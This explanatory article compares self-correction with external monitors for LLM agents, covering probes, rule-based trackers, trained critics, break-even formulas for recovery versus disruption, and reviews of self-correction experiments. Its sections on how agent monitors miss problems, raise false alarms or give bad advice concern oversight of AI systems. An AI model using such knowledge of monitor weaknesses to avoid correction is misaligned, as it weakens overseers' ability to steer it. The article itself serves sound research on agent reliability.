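# Correcting AI agents with a separate monitor or by self-correction when resources are limited

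## What self-correction and outside correction are

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step the model writes some reasoning and an action, usually a call to a tool such as a file reader or a search engine. Software carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text the model reads before its next step. The record of reasoning, actions and observations on one task is the agent's trajectory. On long tasks it can hold hundreds of entries, and a mistake near the start can persist because the model rereads it at every later step.

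Developers can correct an agent mid-task in two broad ways. In self-correction, the agent finds and repairs its own mistakes. In external correction, a separate process judges the trajectory and changes what the agent does next, usually through guidance injection, which adds advice to the agent's context (the text the model reads). External correction attracts people who run small models, or frozen models whose weights (learned numbers) they cannot or will not change, because it does not rely on the agent's ability to judge itself. However, it uses more resources, and mistaken advice can ruin a run that would have succeeded.

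### An agent that keeps rereading a file

Suppose an agent has to fix a calendar program that rejects 29 February. It opens the file that parses dates, searches for the code that uses it, opens the file again, lists the directory, and proposes to open the file a third time. It has not edited anything, so each reading returns the same text.

The example is invented, but the behavior is common. *CORVUS* (2026) counted 834 duplicates among 3,207 file reads (26%) when Claude Sonnet 4 worked on a set of coding tasks. Weaker models also tend to alternate between listing directories and opening files, often without making an edit in between, which *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) calls the navigation trap. Rereading is not always a mistake. According to *CORVUS*, agents also reread because the earlier copy is buried in a long prompt, the file has changed, or they are checking that an edit took effect.

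If the agent corrects itself at this point, it notices the repetition in the record without being prompted, concludes that the leap-year test is the likely fault, and proposes an edit. An outside monitor would instead compare the proposed action with the record and find that the agent is about to reread a file that has not been edited since the first reading. It would then add a message to the context saying that the contents have not changed and that the agent should write a test that reproduces the bug or edit the function. The agent would choose its next action after reading that message.

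Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, write the loop as a formula:

$$r_{t+1} = M(T, H_t, G_t)$$

Here M is the model, T the task, H_t the history after t steps, G_t the guidance injected so far, and r_{t+1} the agent's next response. When the agent works alone, G_t is empty. If the model is frozen, an outside process can change only the history and the guidance, because the user sets T. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent notation in which a critique is appended to the agent's state before the agent picks its next action. In both notations, guidance is added text that changes the probabilities of the agent's next action but does not force a particular one.

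### Intrinsic self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for a model's attempt to fix its first response using only its own capabilities, with no external feedback. The procedure has three prompts: answer the question, review the answer and report problems, then answer again in light of the review. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter condition, that the same model must produce both the first response and the correction with the same information.

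That condition excludes much of what is called self-correction. A model that runs its code, reads the error message and fixes the code has received information it lacked when it wrote the first version. So has a model that checks a claim with a search engine. The condition most clearly excludes the use of oracle labels, which are known right answers that the experimenter uses to steer the process. In the experiments that Huang and colleagues re-examined, the model revised its answer only if the label showed that it was wrong. The procedure therefore could not spoil a correct answer, as a model revising without help is liable to do. Huang and colleagues also point out that someone who already has the right answer has little reason to ask the model.

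Self-correction and outside correction are harder to distinguish in agents, because every tool call brings in outside information. This information counts as external feedback only if it bears on whether the work is correct. A failing test meets that condition, but the text of the date-parsing file does not, because the agent cannot learn from it whether it is on the right path. An agent that breaks off its third reading of the file unprompted has therefore corrected itself intrinsically. If it edits the function after a test fails, it has relied on external feedback, even though no second model was involved.

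Papers differ on what counts as self-correction and what counts as outside correction. *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues, classifies Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes down lessons from earlier attempts and reads them on later ones, as internal feedback. Kamoi and colleagues classify the same method's experiments under external tools and, for one question-answering test, under oracle information. A claim that self-correction works therefore means little unless the reader knows where the feedback came from.

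A model without outside feedback may still have something to check its answer against. A satisfiability puzzle, for example, states every constraint, so a model can check its answer clause by clause. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the largest and steadiest gains from self-correction on these puzzles. Developers can also train a model to correct itself, as *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025) did with two small models on a question-answering task, but that requires changing the weights.

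### The four jobs of an outside system

External correction involves four jobs, and many systems merge some of them. The first is detecting trouble, which the monitor does. Khan and Khan sort an agent's condition into on track, looping, drifting away from the task, and stuck. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) define ten patterns for coding agents, including repeating an earlier action and submitting a fix without testing it. Such patterns are only clues. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran rule-based detectors over 2,500 coding trajectories and concluded that patterns such as search loops mainly indicate difficulty across a body of runs. They do not claim that their detectors explain why any single run failed.

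Whether to intervene is a separate decision, because an agent in trouble may recover unaided, and one that looks confident may still benefit from advice. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) build a controller, ARIA, to make this decision. It acts before a new instruction, when progress stalls and just before final delivery, and each time it either stays silent or consults a stronger model. Its training weighs the final outcome against a penalty for each consultation. Polezhaev and colleagues compare simpler methods: one intervention at a random step within a set window, a fixed probability of intervention at every step, or a tool that the agent calls when it wants a critique. The tool needs no tuned schedule, but it leaves the decision to the agent, which restores some of the dependence on self-assessment that outside correction was supposed to remove.

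The adviser writes the guidance and may be the same model as the monitor. Liu and colleagues argue for separating the two because a model told to diagnose a run and recommend a fix tends to find something to fix, even when the run is going well. In their system, LivePlan, fixed rules detect problem patterns. The adviser is either a stock message for the detected pattern or, if enough steps have passed since the last call, a language model that sees the bug report, the recent steps, the previous advice and the stock message. It recommends a next step and does not rewrite the whole plan.

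The wording of a correction matters too. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) found that agents built on a 4-billion-parameter model gained more from being told exactly what to do than from advice to reason more carefully. The paper suggests this is because a small model has little capacity left to work out when a general principle applies. For the calendar bug, "edit the leap-year test in this function" would then be a better message than "consider whether you are making progress".

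The last job is uptake, which means that the agent understands the guidance and acts on it. Systems differ in how forcefully they intervene. The mildest method appends a message and lets the agent proceed. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a rollback, which undoes the latest action, restores the environment and has the agent try again. LivePlan blocks certain actions before they run, such as submitting an untested fix, but only for a limited number of consecutive attempts, so that the agent cannot stall forever. It lets other actions, such as repeated file reads, go ahead and gives advice afterwards.

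### Degrees of separateness

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, written in ordinary code, that looks for a pattern in the trajectory. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Ledger that closely fits the rereading agent. Ledger counts the agent's edits to each file. When the agent proposes to read a file again, Ledger checks whether anything has changed. It can let the command run, cancel it and refer the agent to the earlier copy, or let a suspicious repetition run with a warning. It makes no calls to a language model. Common agent software already contains cruder rules, such as LangGraph's default limit of 25 steps and a detector in OpenHands that recognizes five kinds of stagnation, both cited by Khan and Khan.

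A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the agent's activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it produces text. Khan and Khan trained one that takes 2,560 numbers from a single layer, averaged over the last ten tokens (word fragments), and returns a probability that the agent's reasoning has degraded. The agent computes those numbers anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. A probe cannot write advice, so something else has to supply the message.

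Their other design makes a second call to the same model every two steps, using a fresh prompt that contains the three latest steps. The model returns a status, a one-sentence reason and, if needed, guidance.

A small trained critic is a different model from the one that runs the agent. Vasudev and colleagues adapted a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict whether a run will fail. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Caddie, a 4-billion-parameter critic that writes an analysis and advice in ordinary language.

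A stronger model reached over a network is at the far end of the range. Liu and colleagues call a stronger adviser a prerequisite, arguing that an adviser no more capable than the agent can offer nothing the agent could not have reached alone. The results with Caddie are evidence against that as a general rule. The critic began as a copy of the 4-billion-parameter agent it would advise, and after training it helped that agent and several larger ones.

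Separate software does not guarantee an independent judgment. On the strict definition, a second call to the same model, reading the same history, is still intrinsic self-correction because it brings in no outside information. It simply runs on a schedule, with a new prompt and a shorter text to read. The probe is also less independent than it looks, because Khan and Khan trained it on labels from the same-model check. They suggest that activations may carry signs of poor reasoning that never reach the model's written output. If so, a probe could be more accurate than the check, but labels from the check cannot establish that. A file counter avoids this problem because the agent's abilities do not affect whether it correctly detects a change to the file.

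### What can be scarce

Few deployers can choose freely among these forms. The table gives the forms that each shortage tends to rule out.

| What is scarce | What it rules out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A trained critic running beside the agent | It needs a second set of weights |
| Time per step | Frequent second calls, to the same model or a hosted one | The agent waits for more text |
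| Money per task | A hosted stronger model on frequent checks | The provider bills each call |
| Network access | Any hosted monitor or adviser | The agent's machine cannot reach it |
| Access to weights | A probe; training the agent to correct itself | Both need the model's internals |
| Labelled data | A probe or a trained critic | Neither can learn without scored examples |

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 4-billion-parameter critic take about 8 gigabytes of memory, and those of a 0.6-billion-parameter critic take about 1.2 gigabytes. Calling the agent's own model a second time needs no new weights, so it is the natural choice on a device whose memory the agent nearly fills, provided the user can tolerate the delay.

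Access to a model's weights can allow someone to read its activations and to alter the model. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can read its activations without altering it, so a frozen model can still have a probe. Someone who rents a model through a provider's interface generally cannot read its activations. Sowietzki and colleagues, who worked with proprietary models, designed ARIA to use only information visible from outside the model: how far the run has come, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether advice has already been given.

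The kind of labelled data needed also varies. The best probe of Khan and Khan relied on only 35 labelled steps, ten of them from degraded reasoning. Vasudev and colleagues used 7,636 steps, each labelled by whether its run eventually succeeded. Caddie needs no labels on individual steps, but it needs tasks with a final result that a program can score, and its training used eight H100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A deployer who cannot train anything might still download a critic, if somebody has published one that suits the task.

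Fixed rules remain usable in every case in the table, but they catch only the problems that somebody wrote a rule for. Wang and colleagues state that Ledger does not assess whether a repair is correct, so it would not catch an agent that reads the calendar file once, confidently edits the wrong function and submits.

### Four ways to fail

A monitor can miss a problem. For example, a rule that checks only for immediate repetition will not detect an agent stuck alternating between two files. Detecting a problem late is often as bad as missing it, because a warning is useless once the agent has submitted its work.

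It can also raise a false alarm, since the third reading may have been a sensible check on an edit. Ledger uses its counters to guard against this. If the agent repeats a read after being referred to an earlier copy, the next attempt goes through.

The advice can be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a coding agent that had fixed an issue on its own. A stronger model then reviewed that run without knowing it had succeeded, and wrote a new plan telling the agent to work in a file that did not exist. Given this plan, the agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and did not fix the issue. Agents do not reliably resist such advice. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading suggestions and found that in the runs that ended badly, the agents complied early; some agents went on to treat the suggestion as their own hypothesis. Those suggestions came from a user, not a monitor, but both kinds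 of advice reach the agent as text in its context.

Finally, models may fail to use good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received targeted feedback from a generator with access to nearly complete correct answers, yet their accuracy levelled off below what such feedback should have allowed. Khan and Khan report a similar result for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, whose measured quality did not change although they received guidance.

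Researchers disagree about which failure matters most. Khan and Khan rank a missed intervention as worse than an unnecessary one. Vasudev and colleagues measure the effects of both by comparing the same tasks with and without the monitor. The recovery rate, r, is the share of otherwise failing runs that succeed with correction. The disruption rate, d, is the share of otherwise successful runs that fail with correction. Missed problems and unused advice lower r, while false alarms and wrong advice raise d. How much weight each rate deserves depends on how often the agent fails without correction.

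## When a correction helps: the arithmetic

When an agent nearly always succeeds, a monitor can ruin more runs than it rescues even if its recovery rate is much higher than its disruption rate, because few runs would have failed without it.

### The break-even condition

Vasudev and colleagues run the agent on the same N tasks with and without correction and sort the results into four counts:

| | Fails with correction | Succeeds with correction |
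|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | A | C (recovered) |
| **Succeeds alone** | B (disrupted) | D |

The runs in A and D end the same way with or without correction, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Let p be the share of runs that fail alone. Then C is r times pN, B is d times (1 − p)N, and dividing by N gives

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Correction pays when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p turns that into

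$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. It depends only on the ratio of d to r, so a method that recovers 2% and disrupts 1% has the same break-even rate (one third) as one that recovers 40% and disrupts 20%.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same condition from the success rate. The recovery rate must be more than (1 − p)/p times the disruption rate, where p is the failure rate. That factor is 3 for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and 19 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. The last column below applies it to a method that recovers 20% of failures.

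| Success rate alone | r must exceed d by a factor of | Highest d that r = 20% can offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 75% | 3 | 6.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.2% |

Vasudev and colleagues tried the rule in a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The agent alone failed 89% of the time. The monitor recovered about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, which is below the agent's 89%. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

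The pilot did gain about that much, but this doesn't test the formula, because r, d and the gain all come from the same runs. Reitich calls the formula an accounting identity for that reason. It becomes a prediction when someone applies r and d to new tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent alone failed 94% of the time, and the pilot's rates would imply a gain of about 8 points. The best variant did improve on the agent alone, but by only 2.8 points.

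Small samples are one reason d is hard to estimate. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three per task. The agent succeeded on its own in only 16 of them, and the monitor spoiled nine of those successes. Even if the runs were independent, a 95% interval for d would run from about 33% to 77%.

Chance also produces recoveries and disruptions. A model that samples its words at random may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next with no monitor present. If an agent solved every task with the same 11% probability, a plain rerun would give r = 11%, d = 89% and no average change in success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers both figures, but a measured r of 12% is still hard to interpret without a plain rerun for comparison.

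The identity can help find inconsistent figures. For the model GLM-4.7, Vasudev and colleagues list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions across two other benchmarks, which would mean a clear net gain. But none of their monitored conditions beat that model's baseline on either benchmark, so a break-even rate computed from those counts would be unreliable. They also sometimes write the condition for a gain as d/r < 1, which is correct for the numbers of runs disrupted and recovered but not for the rates. In the ALFWorld pilot, the rate d was nearly five times r, and the monitor still helped because failures outnumbered successes by about eight to one.

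Papers often report only accuracy before and after correction, which is not enough to determine r and d. Reitich shows this with a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 answers right at first and 183 after revising its work. The model may have changed as few as eight right answers to wrong ones and fixed none of its nine mistakes, or changed as many as 17 and fixed all nine.

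### The same test for self-correction

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe a model that revises its own answers as a two-state Markov model. The answer is either correct or incorrect, and the chance of changing state depends only on the current one. The error-correction rate (ECR) is the chance that a revision turns an incorrect answer into a correct one. The error-introduction rate (EIR) is the chance of the reverse. Accuracy after one revision is therefore

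$$Acc' = Acc\,(1-EIR) + (1-Acc)\,ECR$$

This is higher than Acc when (1 − Acc) × ECR exceeds Acc × EIR. Rearranged, that is their rule for when to iterate:

$$\frac{ECR}{EIR} > \frac{Acc}{1-Acc}$$

With r for ECR, d for EIR and 1 − p for Acc, the rule becomes r/d > (1 − p)/p. Multiplying both sides by p·d gives p·r > (1 − p)·d, which is the condition for an outside monitor. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reaches the same result by counting helpful and harmful changes of answer. This agreement is not independent support for a theory, since both papers rearrange the same identity.

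A deployer can compare the two designs by how much each would change the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time. Self-correction with r = 10% and d = 4% would raise its success rate by 0.2 percentage points, and a monitor with r = 25% and d = 6% would raise it by 3.3. The deployer then has to decide whether the additional 3.1 points are worth the monitor's extra memory, money or delay.

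The rule also explains why Liu and Meng found that an EIR of about 0.5% separated the models that self-correction helped from those it harmed. At 95% accuracy, a model that corrects 10% of its errors breaks even at an EIR of about 0.5%. A less accurate model can break even at a much higher EIR, so 0.5% is not a general limit.

Both r and d depend on which models are paired. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again with another model's worked solutions in view. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right ones to wrong, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. The break-even failure rate was about 41% for the first pairing and 7% for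 the second. Although these were single answers rather than agent runs, the results are a reason not to use values of r and d from an experiment with other models.

The mix of tasks also affects how accurate the predictions are. In another test with the same kind of problem, rates pooled over five levels of difficulty predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 points. When Reitich reweighted the new problems to a single level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

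### Repeating the correction

If one round of correction helps, it is tempting to run several. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out what happens if the two rates stay constant. They use two measures from an earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues. One is the chance that a model keeps a correct answer, which is 1 − d. The other is the chance that it corrects a wrong one, which is r. In the notation used so far, their result for accuracy after t rounds is

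$$Acc_t = U - (1-r-d)^t\,(U - Acc_0), \qquad U = \frac{r}{r+d}$$

Repeated correction moves accuracy toward U, whatever its starting value. U is also the break-even accuracy, since it equals one minus the break-even failure rate. With r = 20% and d = 5%, U is 80%. An agent that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 69% and 72% over three rounds. One that starts at 90% drops to 87.5%, then to about 86%, and keeps falling toward 80% with further rounds.

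If the process never spoils a correct answer, as with oracle labels, d is zero and accuracy climbs toward 100%.

Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round and compared the predicted curves with five actual rounds. The curves matched closely in tests covering eight models and eight datasets. All the tests used intrinsic self-correction, in which the model saw only the question and its latest answer. An agent usually keeps its earlier attempts and any advice in its context, so its chance of recovering may change from round to round.

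*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of models repairing their own programs, gives another reason to doubt that r is constant for agents. It found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. Suppose half the failures have a 40% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The recovery rate is 20% in the first round, 15% in the second and about 11% in the third, because repaired cases leave the pool and a larger share of the remaining failures can't be repaired. If the disruption rate does not fall as well, a loop that helps at first can start to do harm.

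### False alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failing runs and clears 90% of sound ones, and the agent fails 10% of the time. In 1,000 runs, 100 fail and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 sound runs, so half of its 180 alarms are wrong. With the same monitor, nine in ten alarms would be right if the agent failed half the time, but fewer than one in six would be right if it failed 2% of the time.

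Developers often report a monitor's accuracy as AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, most of a high-scoring monitor's alarms can still be false when failures are rare.

Frequent checks make this worse. If a monitor checks a sound run ten times, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, it will interrupt about 65% of sound runs. To leave 90% of them alone, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1% per check.

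A false alarm does harm only if the intervention makes a sound run fail. Suppose advice rescues a quarter of the 90 failing runs that the monitor catches, or 22.5 on average. If advice ruins 10% of the 90 sound runs that the monitor flags, nine runs are lost and the monitor helps overall. If it ruins 30%, 27 are lost and the agent would do better without the monitor.

### What each job contributes to r and d

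The published formulas treat r and d as single numbers. Splitting them by the four jobs of a correction system shows where a deployer could improve them. The split is original analysis, not an experimental finding, and the numbers in its example are invented. For a single intervention, it looks like this:

- r = share of failing runs detected in time × share of those in which the system intervenes × share in which the advice is useful × share in which the agent uses it to succeed
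- d = share of sound runs flagged × share of those in which the system intervenes × share in which the advice misleads × share in which the agent follows it to failure

If a system has values of 90%, 90%, 60% and 50% in the first line and 10%, 90%, 50% and 40% in the second, r is 24.3% and d is 1.8%. For an agent that fails 10% of the time, the gain is 0.8 percentage points. Perfect detection would raise the gain only to 1.1 points, whereas raising uptake from 50% to 75% would raise it to 2.0. The small benefit of perfect detection fits an estimate by Vasudev and colleagues that even perfect failure prediction would have raised success by no more than 4 to 8 points in their setting. But if the share of sound runs flagged doubled from 10% to 20%, the gain would become a loss of 0.8 points.

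An agent that follows good advice more readily may also follow bad advice more readily. If the last value in the second line rose from 40% to 60% along with uptake, the gain would be 1.2 points instead of 2.0.

Intervening less often can make a harmful monitor useful only if the system selects the interventions that are more likely to help. Skipping half of all interventions at random halves both r and d, so the break-even rate stays the same, and a harmful monitor does half as much harm but is still harmful.

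The split leaves out harm that does not depend on bad advice. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when working alone and 100 when the prompt also included material written by Mistral. The request to revise therefore caused some of the damage, and the added text more than tripled it. A deployer can reduce this harm without a better monitor or access to the model's weights, by keeping messages short and not requesting revisions to finished work.

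### Whether judging is easier than producing

Using a small monitor assumes that judging a step takes less capacity than producing it. If the monitor had to be as capable as the agent, a deployer whose hardware has little memory could rarely run a separate one. Khan and Khan base their probe on this assumption and credit it to a system called INSPECTOR, but their reference list gives the wrong authors and title. The correct source is *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which calls the assumption the Semantic Capacity Asymmetry Hypothesis.

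To test it, Li and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model answer mathematics and science questions. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. The researchers then gave the same scoring prompts to small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict the large model's scores from the small models' activations. The probes' predictions were much closer to the large model's scores than the scores the small models wrote out.

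This is good evidence that a small model's activations contain information about how a large model would rate an answer, but weaker evidence that they contain information about correctness, because the probes were trained on DeepSeek-V3's ratings rather than verified results. Li and colleagues also balanced the data so that every score was equally common, so it is unclear how well a probe would work when failures are rare. They explicitly prompted their small models to evaluate, whereas Khan and Khan's probe uses activations from the agent's ordinary work.

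The small models wrote out poor scores, which is evidence against another design that uses few resources, a second call to the agent's own model. Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model produced successful self-correction on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks with unusually favorable features, such as answers that break into parts a model can check one at a time. Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it therefore depends partly on the task. Checking whether a file has changed is far easier than editing it, but checking a leap-year fix without running a test may take as much knowledge as writing it.

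The critics trained by Vasudev and colleagues give the premise some support. The 0.6-billion-parameter critic reached an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks, and none of four 14-billion-parameter versions did better. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to a lack of varied training data, so larger critics might outperform the small one if trained on more varied data. Each label reflected the outcome of a whole run, so a critic could also score well by recognizing hard tasks without knowing which step went wrong.

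Even if the premise holds, it applies only to detection. An adviser has to work out what the agent should do next, which is much closer to producing a step than to judging one. A deployer may be able to detect problems with a small probe but still have no way to get good advice with little compute.

### Missed trouble and needless intervention

Khan and Khan state their monitor's objective as a loss function, a quantity for the system to keep as low as possible:

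$$L = \alpha \cdot \text{missed trouble} + \beta \cdot \text{needless intervention} + \gamma \cdot \text{overhead}$$

The weights are ordered α > β > γ, so overhead counts least. Leaving overhead aside, intervening gives the lower expected loss when q, the probability that the agent is in trouble, exceeds β/(α + β). This threshold is below one half because α is larger than β, so the monitor should intervene even when the agent is probably fine, as long as q is above the threshold.

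A deployer who wants to complete as many tasks as possible needs a different threshold. Let g be the chance that intervening rescues a run in trouble, and h the chance that it ruins a sound one. Intervening raises the expected number of completed tasks when q exceeds h/(g + h). This threshold matches the earlier one only if α/β = g/h, so treating missed trouble as the worse mistake fits this goal only if intervening is more likely to rescue a troubled run than to ruin a sound one.

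That assumption fails for some agents. In the ALFWorld pilot, d was nearly five times r, which suggests that a needless intervention was the worse mistake there. The assumption fails completely for an agent that cannot use advice, as may have been true of the smallest models that Khan and Khan tested. Missing trouble then does no harm, because the message would not have helped. The loss function does not reflect this, since it assigns no penalty to a correct alarm followed by useless advice.

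The ranking makes more sense if the intervention is mild and a missed failure does damage beyond the lost task, for example when an agent is about to delete files or is running up a bill in a loop. Even then, it does not justify a monitor that raises alarms freely. In the example of 1,000 runs, the monitor misses ten failures and flags 90 sound runs, so the missed failures outweigh the false alarms only if α is more than nine times β.

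Putting overhead last suits a deployer with computing power to spare, but not one who pays for every call. The order of the weights also means little until all three terms share a unit, because overhead is an amount of time or money and the other terms are counts of mistakes. A simple remedy is to divide the monitor's cost per task, c, by the value of a completed task, V. The monitor is then worth running when

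$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d > \frac{c}{V}$$

If monitoring costs two cents per task and a completed task is worth a dollar, the monitor has to raise the success rate by more than two percentage points to be worth its cost.

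## Experiments on self-correction, alone and against an outside monitor

Whether an agent needs an outside monitor depends partly on how well it corrects itself. Researchers have mostly measured self-correction on single questions, where a model answers, reviews its answer and answers again. These tests leave out tools and long histories, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

### Why the early gains vanished

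By 2023 several papers had reported that language models improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure on three test sets where it had seemed to work. They used the 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA that require a model to combine several facts. GPT-3.5 answered every question. To save money, they gave GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 a sample of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets.

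Each model could revise its answer up to twice. In one version, the known correct answer determined when to stop, as in the earlier papers. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its current answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, right answers known | Revised once without them | Revised twice without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
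| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | not tested | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Even the gains in the third column are weak evidence of skill. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that is told its answer is wrong and then picks at random among the untried options will find the right one within two attempts half the time. Starting from 75.8%, that would raise accuracy to about 88%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

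Without access to the correct answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, so asking a model to find problems with its answer can push it toward one of them.

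Some of the earlier gains came from having several answers to choose from rather than from self-correction. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticize one another's answers. Debate with nine responses per question scored 83.0% on GSM8K, but a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. It is fair to compare a monitor with voting too, since a deployer could use the monitor's calls for extra attempts instead. However, voting is harder to apply to an agent that edits files than to a model that returns a number.

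Another gain from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task, a model had to use 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it had to use all of them. In the original paper, self-correction raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt and got 81.8% from a single call. Adding the self-correction step lowered the figure to 75.1%.

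These findings concern reasoning, and Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction can improve the style or safety of a response, because a model can often tell whether a reply is inappropriate even when it cannot tell whether a proof is wrong. They also recommend using outside feedback when it is available, such as the result of running a program.

### Neutral prompts and temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, attributed much of the damage from self-correction to the procedure used. A prompt that tells a model to find problems with its answer implies that the answer is wrong. A temperature above zero, which makes the choice of words partly random, can also change a model's verdict by chance.

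They tested four models on six datasets at a temperature of zero. One set of prompts came from Huang and colleagues. Another asked the model whether its answer was correct or incorrect. A neutral set avoided both words and asked the model to verify that its response was the most appropriate. The table shows average accuracy with the Huang prompts and the neutral prompts.

| Model | First answer | After "find problems" | After neutral prompts |
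|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |

Neutral wording removed the large losses, but the gains were only 0.6 to 1.1 points and required three prompts instead of one. The gains also varied across datasets. GPT-3.5 improved from 31% to 47% on HotpotQA, but by less than half a point on three of the other five datasets.

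The evidence on temperature is less convincing. Raising the temperature made self-correction worse for GPT-3.5 but had little effect on GPT-4. Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, and both lost accuracy, so randomness cannot explain the whole decline.

Prompt wording explains more of it, at least for some models. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, accuracy after two rounds fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. Each drop is one question in 200. With the same request, Llama-2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K. Despite their contradictory titles, the two papers have compatible measurements for the GPT-4 models, whose accuracy changes little after a carefully worded review.

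Liu and Meng found a similar effect with GPT-4o-mini. Telling it to verify before revising cut the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones from 2% to zero, and turned a 6.2-point loss in accuracy into a 0.2-point gain. A 2% rate can remove only about two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. For a deployer, changing the prompt is the cheapest way to lower that rate. A substantial gain also requires the agent to fix more of its wrong answers, which Liu and Meng suspect depends on training.

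### Model size and planted errors

Khan and Khan argue for outside guidance partly because small models are bad at correcting themselves, and they wrongly cite Huang and colleagues as having demonstrated this for models below approximately 13 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did not compare models by size. The only model they tested with a published size, Llama-2, has 70 billion parameters, and they reported losses for large models too. Their paper therefore gives no reason to think that self-correction becomes reliable above 13 billion parameters or that it is impossible below.

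Other experiments did include small models. With neutral prompts, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the table above gained slightly more than GPT-4-Turbo. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics and logic. Average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 81.2% with 3 billion parameters, from 81.6% to 85.9% with 7 billion, and from 73.7% to 85.4% with 14 billion.

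They tentatively suggest that larger models correct themselves better. But the largest model's first answers were unusually poor, well below the smallest model's, which left it more room to improve, and it finished just behind the middle model. The trend may therefore reflect a problem with those first answers, such as their format, more than an ability that grows with size.

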